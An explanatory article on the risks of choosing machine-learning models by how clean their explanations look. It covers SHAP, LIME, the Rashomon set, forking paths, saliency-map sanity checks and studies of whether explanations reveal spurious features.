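# Choosing a Machine-Learning Model Because Its Explanations Look Clean: Risks and Safeguards

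## What it means to choose a model by its explanations

A machine-learning model takes recorded facts about a case, called features, and predicts an outcome, such as whether a borrower will default or a patient will recover. Many models combine features in ways too complex for people to follow directly, so analysts use a second procedure to produce an explanation, usually a ranking of the features that mattered most. Explanation-driven model selection means choosing or tuning a model partly by how those explanations look.

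FICO, an American credit-scoring company, released 23 features of borrowers' credit histories for a 2018 competition to predict who would default. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained seven kinds of model on these data and got test accuracies between roughly 70% and 74%. For four of the models, they then shuffled one feature at a time across borrowers and measured how much the model's loss (its average error) rose.

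| Model | Test accuracy | Rise in loss: outside risk score | Rise in loss: recent credit inquiries | Rise in loss: share of credit limit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

Suppose a lender has to choose between the boosted trees and the additive model. The trees lean on an outside risk score, which most loan officers would find sensible. The additive model leans on recent credit inquiries and ignores how much of their limit borrowers have used, which looks odd. Accuracy does not settle the matter, because the gap of 1.5 points is smaller than the margin of error on either figure. A lender who takes the trees because their list reads better has chosen by explanation. (The odd-looking model, as it happens,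 is the one simple enough for a person to read in full.)

### Attributions, held-out data and the Rashomon set

The percentages in the table are attributions, scores for how much each feature contributed, and they describe a model as a whole. Other methods explain one prediction at a time. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which starts from the model's average prediction and shares out the distance between that average and the prediction for the case at hand:

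f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here φ₀ is the average prediction and φᵢ is the SHAP value of feature i. For example, suppose the average predicted default risk is 30%. Learning that an applicant has nearly exhausted a credit limit raises the prediction to 45%, and then learning of several recent inquiries raises it to 50%. In the opposite order, the inquiries raise it from 30% to 40% and the nearly exhausted limit raises it from 40% to 50%. SHAP averages each feature's effect over both orders, so the limit gets 12.5 points and the inquiries get 7.5, which add up to the 20-point increase over the average.

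Lundberg and Lee proved that only one such way of sharing satisfies three properties they considered desirable, including that the shares add up to the prediction. The theorem determines the shares for a given model, but it gives no reason to expect similar shares from a different model with the same accuracy.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) takes a different approach, called LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, with some words deleted or some image patches greyed out, and runs the model on each. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and uses its coefficients as the explanation. Formally, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g approximates the original model f near the case x, πₓ defines "near", and Ω penalises complexity in g.

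Analysts divide their data to measure accuracy fairly. In *Predicting Donor Kidney Discard Using Machine Learning*, Schliephacke, Schult and colleagues (2026) used records of 4,080 deceased donors in Germany to predict which donors would have both kidneys go unused. They kept 817 donors as held-out data, for the final evaluation only. The final models learned from 2,773 of the remaining donors, the training data. The researchers used the other 490, the validation data, to decide when to stop training and where to set thresholds. Validation data are no longer an independent test of a model once researchers have used them to make choices about it, and neither is an explanation that helped them choose the model.

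Many models often perform about equally well on held-out data. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four people give different accounts of one murder. The Rashomon set contains every model M whose loss is within a small margin ε of the loss of the best model, M*: loss(M) ≤ loss(M*) + ε. The analyst picks ε, so the size of the set depends partly on judgement. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) describes such models as fitting the data equally well while processing the data in substantially different ways, which is possible because the features contain overlapping information.

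### Unfaithful explanations and unrepresentative ones

An explanation can be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects what the model does. They imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting random content words in the text when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the correct answers would come with nicer-looking explanations, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need one.

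An odd explanation can also be true. Caruana (2017), a Microsoft researcher, described in a talk a rule-learning program that predicted deaths from pneumonia and learned that a history of asthma lowered the risk. The pattern was real. Asthmatics went to hospital sooner and got aggressive treatment, often in intensive care, so fewer of them died. Using the rule to decide whom to admit would still have been dangerous. Caruana added that a neural network trained for the same task had probably learned the same pattern, where nobody could see it. A hospital that preferred the network because nothing in it looked strange would have faced the same danger without any warning of it.

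The other failure can occur even with a perfect explanation method. An explanation may describe the chosen model correctly while most equally good models work differently, which makes it faithful but unrepresentative. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that even a faithful attribution depends on which model training happened to produce. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana B (2026) measured how often explanations differ between pairs of models that gave the same predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the two models' SHAP rankings had a rank correlation below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). In the paper's illustration, two models both rate a defendant as high-risk, but one model's explanation attributes the rating mainly to prior convictions and the other's mainly to age.

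Both accounts can be true of their models, but neither shows that prior convictions or age drives reoffending. Likewise, "recent inquiries hardly matter" is true of the boosted trees in the credit example but unsupported as a claim about borrowers.

Some researchers would not separate unfaithfulness from unrepresentativeness. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. On that assumption, if two models make the same predictions but get conflicting explanations, the explanation method must be unfaithful, and unrepresentativeness is not a separate problem. The assumption is hard to defend on finite data, because two models can give the same yes or no for every borrower on file and still differ in the probabilities behind those answers, or on combinations of features that no borrower on file has.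 SHAP and LIME, as people usually run them, probe the model on such made-up combinations.

Different models can also produce similar explanations. In the kidney study, logistic regression, random forests and neural networks performed about equally well, and SHAP ranked donor age and markers of kidney function highest across the models. Schliephacke and colleagues had compared several models, so they could report that this sensible-looking explanation was also widely shared.

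### What a search does to the evidence

Suppose a lender would prefer that applicants' age not appear among its model's three most important features, and suppose that 10% of the equally accurate models rank age lower than that. If the lender names one model in advance, the chance of the welcome ranking is 10%. If it trains 20 independent models and keeps the one it likes best, the chance that at least one of them obliges is

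1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

Five models already give 41%, and ten give 65%.

The search also makes the low ranking of age in the lender's chart very weak evidence that age does not matter to default. Suppose 10% of good models rank age low when age matters and 90% do when it does not. If the lender names one model in advance, a low ranking is nine times as likely when age does not matter as when it does. If the lender searches through 20 models, the chance of finding at least one low ranking is 88% when age matters and nearly 100% when it does not, a ratio of about 1.1.

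Real candidates share training data and usually much of their code, so they are not independent. Twenty identical copies would leave the chance at 10%, and twenty models that overlap enough to behave like five independent ones would put it near 41%. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, simulated the corresponding problem in significance testing. With no real effect to find, a researcher who tries ten uncorrelated outcome measures at the usual 5% threshold gets a false positive about 40% of the time, and less often as the measures become more correlated. Thackshanaramana B found that tree-based models trained on the same division of the data ranked features identically, so a twentieth such model barely raises the chance, while the first linear model may raise it considerably. The chance can also exceed the 88% for twenty independent models if the search picks candidates for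 being unlike one another or steers towards the wanted ranking.

### Forking paths

Statisticians call this problem p-hacking. Head, Holman and colleagues (2015), in *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, describe it as collecting or selecting data or analyses until nonsignificant results become significant. They found that it was widespread, but that its effect was probably weak compared with the real effects scientists were measuring. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to explanations in *X-Hacking*, their name for the practice.

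The word "hacking" suggests a culprit, and often there is none. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish four procedures, writing y for the data and φ for the analyst's choices:

1. There is only one possible test, T(y).
2. The researcher picks one of many possible tests before seeing the data, T(y; φ).
3. The researcher runs one test, but would have run a different one had the data come out differently, T(y; φ(y)).
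4. The researcher runs many tests and reports the best.

Gelman and Loken think most researchers follow procedure 3. When critics accuse them of relying on data-dependent choices, these researchers take it as an accusation of fishing, which is procedure 4, and truthfully reply that they ran a single analysis.

An analyst can do the same in good faith. The first model ranks a strange feature at the top. The analyst investigates, decides that the feature's missing values were badly filled in, fixes them and retrains. The new ranking looks right, so the analyst stops. The repair may well have been justified, but if the first ranking had looked sensible, the analyst would not have inspected the feature and the bad values would have stayed. If the analyst would have kept revising through as many as five models, the 41% from the earlier calculation applies (again treating the models as independent),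 even when the first model looked fine and the analyst trained only one.

The effect of a search is harder to work out for explanations than for p-values. A significance test has a stated false-positive rate, so a critic can work out how far a search has inflated it. For explanations, nobody states how often a good model would produce a sensible-looking ranking by luck.

The forks in explanation work come at several points:

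- The model family, such as trees, linear models or neural networks. Thackshanaramana B found much lower agreement between families than within them.
- Hyperparameters, the settings an analyst fixes before training, such as the depth of a tree, along with the preparation of the data. Sharma and colleagues point out that each such decision can be defensible on its own and that publications often report them poorly.
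- The random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training. Rudin and colleagues cite work on medical images and health records in which a change of seed alone could dramatically alter how the final model behaved.
- The explanation method. On a heart-diagnosis dataset, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that the SHAP variants shared their ten most important features with a method built for trees, while LIME ranked the top features differently. Even one method applied to one model and one case can return several explanations, as *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes. LIME's reliance on random samples is one source of such variation.
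- The examples shown. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that people who inspect visualizations by eye can cherry-pick, intentionally or not, and that a striking picture gives a feeling of comprehension whether or not it is faithful.

Changing the model family, hyperparameters or random seed produces a different model, whose explanation may be unrepresentative. If only the explanation method or the examples change, the model stays the same, but the explanation may be unfaithful to it or one-sided.

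It can still be reasonable to prefer a model that makes sense. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis, in both the training and validation data. A model that used the number would score well in validation, but an explanation that listed "patient ID" would expose the problem. Rudin and colleagues go further and treat a large Rashomon set as an opportunity, since users can choose a model from it that agrees with what they know of the field without losing accuracy. *Position* (2024) also counts compatibility with domain knowledge among the reasonable grounds for choosing a model.

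Domain knowledge may not narrow the field to one model, however, because several incompatible models can fit both the data and the relevant domain knowledge equally well (*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, 2026). And if a model is chosen because it agrees with existing knowledge, that agreement is not new evidence for the knowledge. A lender may have good reason to deploy the boosted trees because their reliance on an outside risk score matches long experience of lending, but it cannot then present that reliance as fresh evidence that the experience was right.

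## The 2016 LIME experiments: choosing the better classifier from its explanations

The experiments in which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME are the best evidence that explanations can help people pick the better model. Ribeiro and colleagues started from the problem with validation accuracy seen in the patient-ID example. A model can score well by relying on a spurious feature, which predicts the answer in the collected data but not where the model will be used. People can recognise such a feature in an explanation because they know things that are not in the data.

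### How LIME explains one prediction

Take a message that a classifier has labelled as being about atheism. To make its altered copies and fit its small linear model, LIME takes five steps:

1. It rewrites the message as a row of ones, one for each distinct word. The classifier may work on quite different inputs, but the explanation has to use units that people can read. For a photograph, the units are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
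2. It makes thousands of altered copies (15,000 in the simulated experiments). For each copy it picks at random how many words to keep, and then which ones. A deleted word becomes a zero.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy z and records the probability f(z).
4. It gives each copy a weight, πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original message x and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
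5. It fits a linear model g that uses at most K words, making the weighted error Σ πₓ(z)(f(z) − g(z′))² as small as it can, where z′ is the copy's row of ones and zeros. A regression method called the lasso, which pushes most coefficients to zero, selects the K words, and least squares then sets their coefficients.

Suppose the classifier puts the chance of atheism at 90% for the full message, 50% without the word "Posting", 88% without "religion" and 48% without either. The model g = 0.48 + 0.40 × Posting + 0.02 × religion matches all four probabilities, so LIME attributes 40 percentage points to "Posting" and 2 to "religion". A model this simple rarely matches a real classifier exactly, so the weights determine which copies g has to match most closely.

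LIME cannot explain some kinds of behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro", where no list of image patches can explain the label. If a classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the case being explained, no short linear model will describe it faithfully, though an analyst can measure how well g fits the classifier's predictions on the altered copies.

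Each explanation covers one prediction, and people judging a whole model have time to read only a few. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a procedure, submodular pick, for choosing which cases to show. It explains every available case and gives word j an importance of Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|), where Wᵢⱼ is the word's coefficient in the explanation of case i. It then repeatedly picks the case whose explanation adds the most importance from words not yet covered, so a spurious word that appears in many explanations is likely to reach the user early. The selected cases are guaranteed to cover at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the importance that the best possible selection would cover.

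### Simulated users and planted features

The first test of model choice, which had no human participants, used 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, to be classified as positive or negative. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to each set. In the training and validation data, each artificial feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other, so a review containing it was twice as likely to belong to the second class as to the first. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of the reviews in each class, so it did not help predict the class.

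They then trained pairs of random forests, models that combine the votes of many decision trees (30 in this case). They kept training pairs until the two forests were within 0.1% of each other in validation accuracy but at least 5% apart in test accuracy, so validation accuracy could not show which forest was better.

The simulated user looked at explanations for a few validation reviews and marked every artificial feature in them as untrustworthy. For each prediction in the validation set, it then removed the marked features from LIME's linear model and counted the prediction as untrustworthy if the answer changed. The user chose the forest with fewer untrustworthy predictions, and the choice was correct if that forest also had the higher test accuracy.

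Over 800 runs, the simulated user chose the better random forest more often with LIME than with a rival method that deletes the most influential words until the prediction changes. Submodular pick helped most when the user saw only a few reviews. But this user recognised every artificial feature and never mistook a genuine word for one. The test therefore measured whether LIME's explanations include the bad features, but not whether people would recognise them.

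### Christianity against atheism

People took over that part in the next experiment. The classifier had to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of online discussion posts. The word "Posting", which comes from the message header, appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a shorter account of the work, reports the same pattern in the test posts, where the word appeared in almost 20% of posts but in only two about Christianity. Accuracy on the test posts therefore could not expose the problem.

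The researchers trained one classifier on the original posts and another on a cleaned version, from which they had removed many features that would not carry over to other texts. To test how well each classifier worked outside this dataset, they collected 819 new web pages for each class.

| Classifier | Accuracy on the usual test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
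| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Someone choosing by the usual test would pick the original classifier, which scored 5.4 points higher on that test but 11.7 points lower on the web pages.

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who knew something about religion but were not machine-learning experts. Each saw six posts with the two classifiers' explanations side by side, then said which classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Each explanation had at most six words. The researchers shuffled the order of the posts and the positions of the classifiers.

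Ribeiro and colleagues tested four settings, with 100 users in each, combining LIME or the word-deletion method with random or submodular choice of posts. With LIME and submodular choice, 89% of users chose the cleaned classifier, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Word deletion with random posts did worst, at 68%, and the other two settings scored 75% and 80%.

That is a large effect, but every user compared the same two classifiers. The 89% measures how easily people noticed one flaw, and it is only weak evidence of how often explanations would point to the better of two models in general. The study also had no group that saw the posts and predictions without explanations. *Two4Two (2021)*, which introduced a synthetic dataset for studies of this kind, lists the 2016 paper among those that show a method can work but do not compare it with a simple baseline.

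### Removing bad words

In a further experiment, crowd workers tried to repair the original classifier. Ten workers each read ten explained posts and marked words to delete, and the researchers retrained the classifier once for each worker. Five new workers then reviewed each of those ten classifiers, which produced 50 new ones, and another round produced 250. With submodular pick, average accuracy on the web pages rose from 57% to 74%, while the classifier that the researchers had cleaned themselves reached 69.0%. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average. The workers largely agreed on which words to delete. Of about 200 words removed, 174 were picked by at least half of the workers and 68 by all of them.

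Tuning the model by its explanations over three rounds did not inflate the result, though it could easily have become a search for whatever looked best. The workers never saw the web pages or knew they existed, and the 74% is an average over all the paths through the three rounds. The figure for the best of the 250 classifiers would have been higher.

### Huskies and wolves

For the last experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a bad classifier on purpose, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

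Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the model labeled one husky in snow as a wolf and one wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

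The students always saw the explanations second, so some might have noticed the snow on a second look even without them. The study also included no good model, so a student who had become suspicious of everything would have scored perfectly.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) dealt with both problems in a larger version of the experiment, with 242 people. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, or none, and then predicted the model's answers on new photographs, a task that general suspicion does not help with. The study tested six explanation methods, but not LIME. After three rounds of training, people who had seen heat maps from a method called Grad-CAM predicted 84% of the answers correctly, compared with 63% for people who had seen no explanations. Two of the other five methods also gave a statistically significant improvement. A control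 group saw heat maps unrelated to the model and got 61% right, so having something extra to look at did not by itself help.

### Why the choices came out right

In every one of these experiments, the researchers knew what was wrong with the bad model before anyone looked at an explanation. They had planted the artificial features, they knew about the message headers, and they had put the wolves in snow. An analyst with two similarly accurate models does not know whether either has a flaw, and a strange feature may be perfectly sound, like the recent credit inquiries in the additive model for loans. (Later tests of saliency maps, attributions drawn as heat maps over an image, examined what happens when users do not know which flaw to expect.)

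The classifiers' flaws were also easy to identify without training, since "Posting" has nothing to do with God and snow is not part of a wolf. By contrast, when Colin and colleagues asked people to predict a network's answers on images of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which it had misclassified, none of the six explanation methods helped. They suspect that the heat maps failed because they show which parts of an image a network uses but not what it detects there. For example, highlighting an ear helps little if both foxes have ears and only the shape differs.

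People may also see an irrelevant feature clearly and not mind it. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people a simulated AI that judged whether someone near a railway line was in danger. Sets of similar images showed which features it had used. If all the images in a set had the same background, the AI was relying on scenery irrelevant to the danger. An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity could be a bad sign, but 40 of them rated the AI about the same whether or not it relied on the background, 14 rated it higher when it did, and only 5 rated it lower.

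LIME did much worse when people had to choose among ordinary networks. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) asked 120 people which of three image classifiers would be most accurate on new data. The classifiers' accuracy differed widely (84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%), but they made identical predictions on the five test images, so people could tell them apart only by their explanations. With LIME, people chose correctly 37% to 38% of the time, barely better than the one in three expected from guessing. A typed conversation with an expert raised that to 53%. With Grad-CAM, people were right 81% to 82% of the time before any conversation. These conditions were favourable because Zhang and colleagues had selected images on which the better networks had more sensible explanations, which an analyst could not do without already knowing which network was better.

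The 2016 experiments also gave some evidence that LIME's explanations were faithful. In a separate check on the book and DVD reviews, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any prediction, so they knew which words mattered. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered between 90% and 98% of those words, compared with 37% to 64% for the word-deletion method and about 20% for ten random words. These results strongly support LIME's faithfulness, but the check has two gaps. The score does not penalize explanations for including words that did not matter, and the models were simple enough to read directly, whereas the classifiers that people then judged were more complex. Analysts can repeat the check on simple models of their own, but they have no list of true features for the complex model they want to understand.

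An ordinary analyst often lacks independent data like the web pages. Without those pages, the researchers would have had only the figures of 94.0% and 88.6%, and the 89% of users who preferred the cleaned classifier would have appeared to be wrong. An analyst who has such data can compare the two models on it and does not need explanations to choose between them. Choosing by explanations is therefore most tempting when nobody can check the choice. An analyst without such data can still use explanations to decide what data to collect. For example, seeing "Posting" at the top of a list is a good reason to collect some texts without message headers and test both classifiers on those.

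## Saliency maps: clean images from random and flawed networks

For image classifiers, the usual explanation is a saliency map, or heat map. Given a photo of a bird, some methods produce nearly the same map, with the bright pixels neatly on the bird, even when the network's weights are random numbers. A neat map from one of these methods therefore doesn't show that a trained network uses the bird to recognise it.

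### From a class score to a heat map

An image classifier computes one score for each class. The simplest saliency map takes the score S for one class, usually the predicted one, and finds its derivative with respect to every pixel of the image x:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

The software runs the image through the network, then works backwards from the score, layer by layer, to the pixels. This is called backpropagation. Each pixel gets a number that measures how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Most displays drop the signs and show larger values as brighter.

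For a toy network with two pixels and the score S = 3x₁ − 0.5x₂, the map is (3, −0.5). Different weights would give a different map, as they should. In a real network the derivatives also depend on the image, and the resulting maps look grainy. Researchers have proposed many variants, often guided by how the pictures look:

- Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's own value.
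- Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images.
- SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image.
- Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which gives much crisper pictures.
- Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels and produces a coarse blob. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that blob by the guided backpropagation map to sharpen it.

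### Randomising the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether these maps depend on what a network has learned. They started with Inception v3, a network trained to name the objects in photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers, block by block from the output down, until no learned weights remained. After each step they redrew the map and compared it with the original. They did the same with smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

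They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, because the labels it learned had nothing to do with the pictures. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps cannot be showing how images relate to their correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps hardly changed no matter how much of the network was randomized. When the network was trained on shuffled digit labels, guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the network's answer.

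Gradient × input and integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Randomising just the top layers scrambled the signs of the values, and the rank correlation between the old and new signed maps dropped to about zero. But with the signs removed, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of the bird was still visible with several blocks randomised. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a later review, counts only two of the tested methods as passing fully, and points out that some similarity measures detected changes that an analyst judging by eye would miss.

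### Why an outline survives

Multiplying the gradient by the input is enough to make a digit's shape appear in the saliency map, whatever the network has learned. The background pixels in the digit images are zero, so their product with any gradient is zero, and only the digit's pixels can show up in the map.

Convolution also produces outlines. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a network with a single layer, which slides one 3 × 3 filter w over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Away from the border, the derivative at pixel (i, j) is

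∂S/∂x_ij = Σ_p Σ_q a_(i+p, j+q) · w_pq, with p and q running over −1, 0 and 1.

Here a is 1 where the filter's result was positive and 0 where it was not. In a uniform patch of sky, neighbouring positions all have the same pattern of ones and zeros, so every pixel gets the same value. At the edge of a wing, the pattern changes and so does the value. This argument holds even if the filter has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar happens in deeper networks, but the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that even SmoothGrad, which it counts as passing the test, turns into a noisy edge detector under randomisation rather than pure noise.

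An edge detector uses no trained model, yet it produces images very similar to some saliency maps. People expect a bird classifier to rely on the bird's edges, so an image that highlights those edges seems to confirm their expectation.

### Is the method at fault, or the image?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the test images alone could have produced the 2018 result. A digit is the only thing in its image, and even a random network may respond to it, so a good method could highlight the digit for both the trained and the random network. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher tests it on.

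They proposed comparing maps across several tasks t that could have produced the same image:

Λ(x) = Σ_t [E(x; M_t) − E(x; M′)] · Pr(t | x)

where M_t is a network trained on task t and M′ is a random one. To apply this, they designed tasks in which the right map should differ from a random network's. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell damaged digits from whole ones. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed. Its map of the trained network lit up the espresso alone, while its map of the random network lit up both halves.

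The evidence consists of example maps, but they are enough to show that guided backpropagation responds to the weights, so the claim that the method is independent of the model was too strong. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should explain a model with a method whose output doesn't depend on it. They object that, on well-chosen tasks, the test is so easy to pass that it can't separate good methods from bad ones.

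If the objection is correct, even a sound method can produce a clean map of an untrained network whenever the photograph contains one central object, as many do. Someone choosing between models therefore still cannot tell from a clean map what the network has learned.

Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to HiT, an image classifier built on the newer transformer design, and found that HiT's maps changed greatly as the weights became random. That result covers only HiT's maps and does not show how the methods that failed in 2018 would perform on transformers.

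### Flaws that the user does not suspect

A saliency map can depend on a model's weights and still fail to reveal that the model is bad. In the husky and wolf study, the students already had a strong hint from the model's mistakes. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanations without such a hint in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

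Researchers planted three spurious features in training images: a hospital's initials, a striped pattern and a blurred background. Each marked a single class. For instance, in a dataset for estimating bone age, the initials "MGH" appeared on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. The other datasets contained knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds.

To check whether a network had learned the planted feature, they added the feature to images the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often its prediction switched to the marked class. They called a network spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every feature and class.

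They then compared maps using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look. Identical pictures score 1 and random ones score close to 0. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the scores for the initials on hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Better if | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
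| Known signal: spurious network on marked images, against an ideal map showing only the initials | High | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern: spurious against normal network, both on unmarked images | Low | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| False alarm: normal against spurious network, both on marked images | Low | 0.51 | 0.68 |

Guided backpropagation seems to work best when the user already suspects the initials and examines an image that has them. For everyone else, it is the more misleading of the two methods. On unmarked X-rays, its maps for the spurious network look much like those for the normal one. On marked X-rays, it tends to highlight the initials even when the network ignores them, perhaps because printed letters have sharp edges. All the attribution methods struggled with the blurred background, even when the comparison assumed the user knew about the blur.

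The gradient's 0.37 is harder to interpret. By the rule of thumb, the two networks' maps were only weakly similar, so there was a difference to see. But a user without a normal version of the network for comparison would not know that anything had changed, let alone that the cause was a set of initials absent from the image.

### What 200 users did with the explanations

In the 2022 study, 200 people also rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. Participants saw either SmoothGrad maps, the training images that most influenced the prediction, or scores from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the analyst names in advance. A control group saw only predictions. The table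 gives the median ratings.

| Shown to users | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led unwarned users to reject the spurious model, and that among warned users only those with TCAV did so. The median ratings are slightly more favorable to explanations than that conclusion suggests. SmoothGrad users rated the spurious model one point below the normal one, with or without a warning, while users who saw only predictions did not rate it lower. But the SmoothGrad users' median rating for the spurious model was still 3, the middle of the scale, and a team that had already built the model would probably go ahead with it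 at that rating.

TCAV did best after a warning, which makes sense because someone has to name the concept before TCAV can test it. But an analyst who can name the suspected feature can test it more directly, without an explanation method, by adding the initials to a few hundred X-rays and counting how many of the network's answers change. The researchers checked their own networks this way.

### A classifier that could spot the flawed networks

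Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, got a more favourable result on what seems to be the same question. They replaced the human user with a second classifier, which predicts from an explanation whether it came from a spurious network.

For each planted feature (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole picture), they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each kind, computed on images that neither the networks nor the classifier had trained on. The score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, and 50% means the explanations carry no usable information about the flaw.

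With integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of shapes, dSprites, and at least 98.7% of the time on another, 3dshapes. It did almost as well on 3dshapes images that lacked the planted feature and belonged to classes the feature had never marked. Cardozo and colleagues say these maps show no obvious sign a person could use. The classifier was right 68% to 89% of the time with influential training images, and 57% to 74% of the time with explanations based on concepts.

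Part of the disagreement comes from the measure used. Structural similarity gives one overall score for a pair of pictures, which can hide a small but consistent difference. In a check with made-up explanations, Cardozo and colleagues found that maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, against 1.000 for perfect maps. The same noise scored 51% on their own measure, as noise should.

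The larger difference is in what the observer knew. The classifier learned from thousands of labelled explanations, half of them from networks with the very flaw that it later had to detect. A user in the 2022 study had one model, no labelled examples and perhaps no idea that a flaw existed. So the two results are compatible: the maps can contain information about a flaw that people looking at them do not find. The flaw was "unknown" to the classifier only in the sense that nobody described it in words. (It is also a long way from coloured shapes to X-rays, and the near-perfect figures may not survive the trip.)

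An analyst could copy the method by planting a suspected flaw in a hundred networks and training a detector on their maps. This might be worthwhile when adding the feature to real images is difficult. It would not help with a flaw nobody has thought to plant.

### Votes for the more trustworthy picture

Some researchers have skipped the question of what users can detect and asked which maps they trust. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, proposed an improvement on Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM gives each pattern detector in the last convolutional layer a weight equal to its average gradient,

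w_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂S/∂A_ij,

where A is the detector's grid of responses and Z is the number of cells in that grid. It then adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part. A detector that responds to a small area gets a small weight, so a second dog or the far end of a snake can fade from the map. Grad-CAM++ weights the gradients cell by cell to prevent this, and its maps cover objects more completely.

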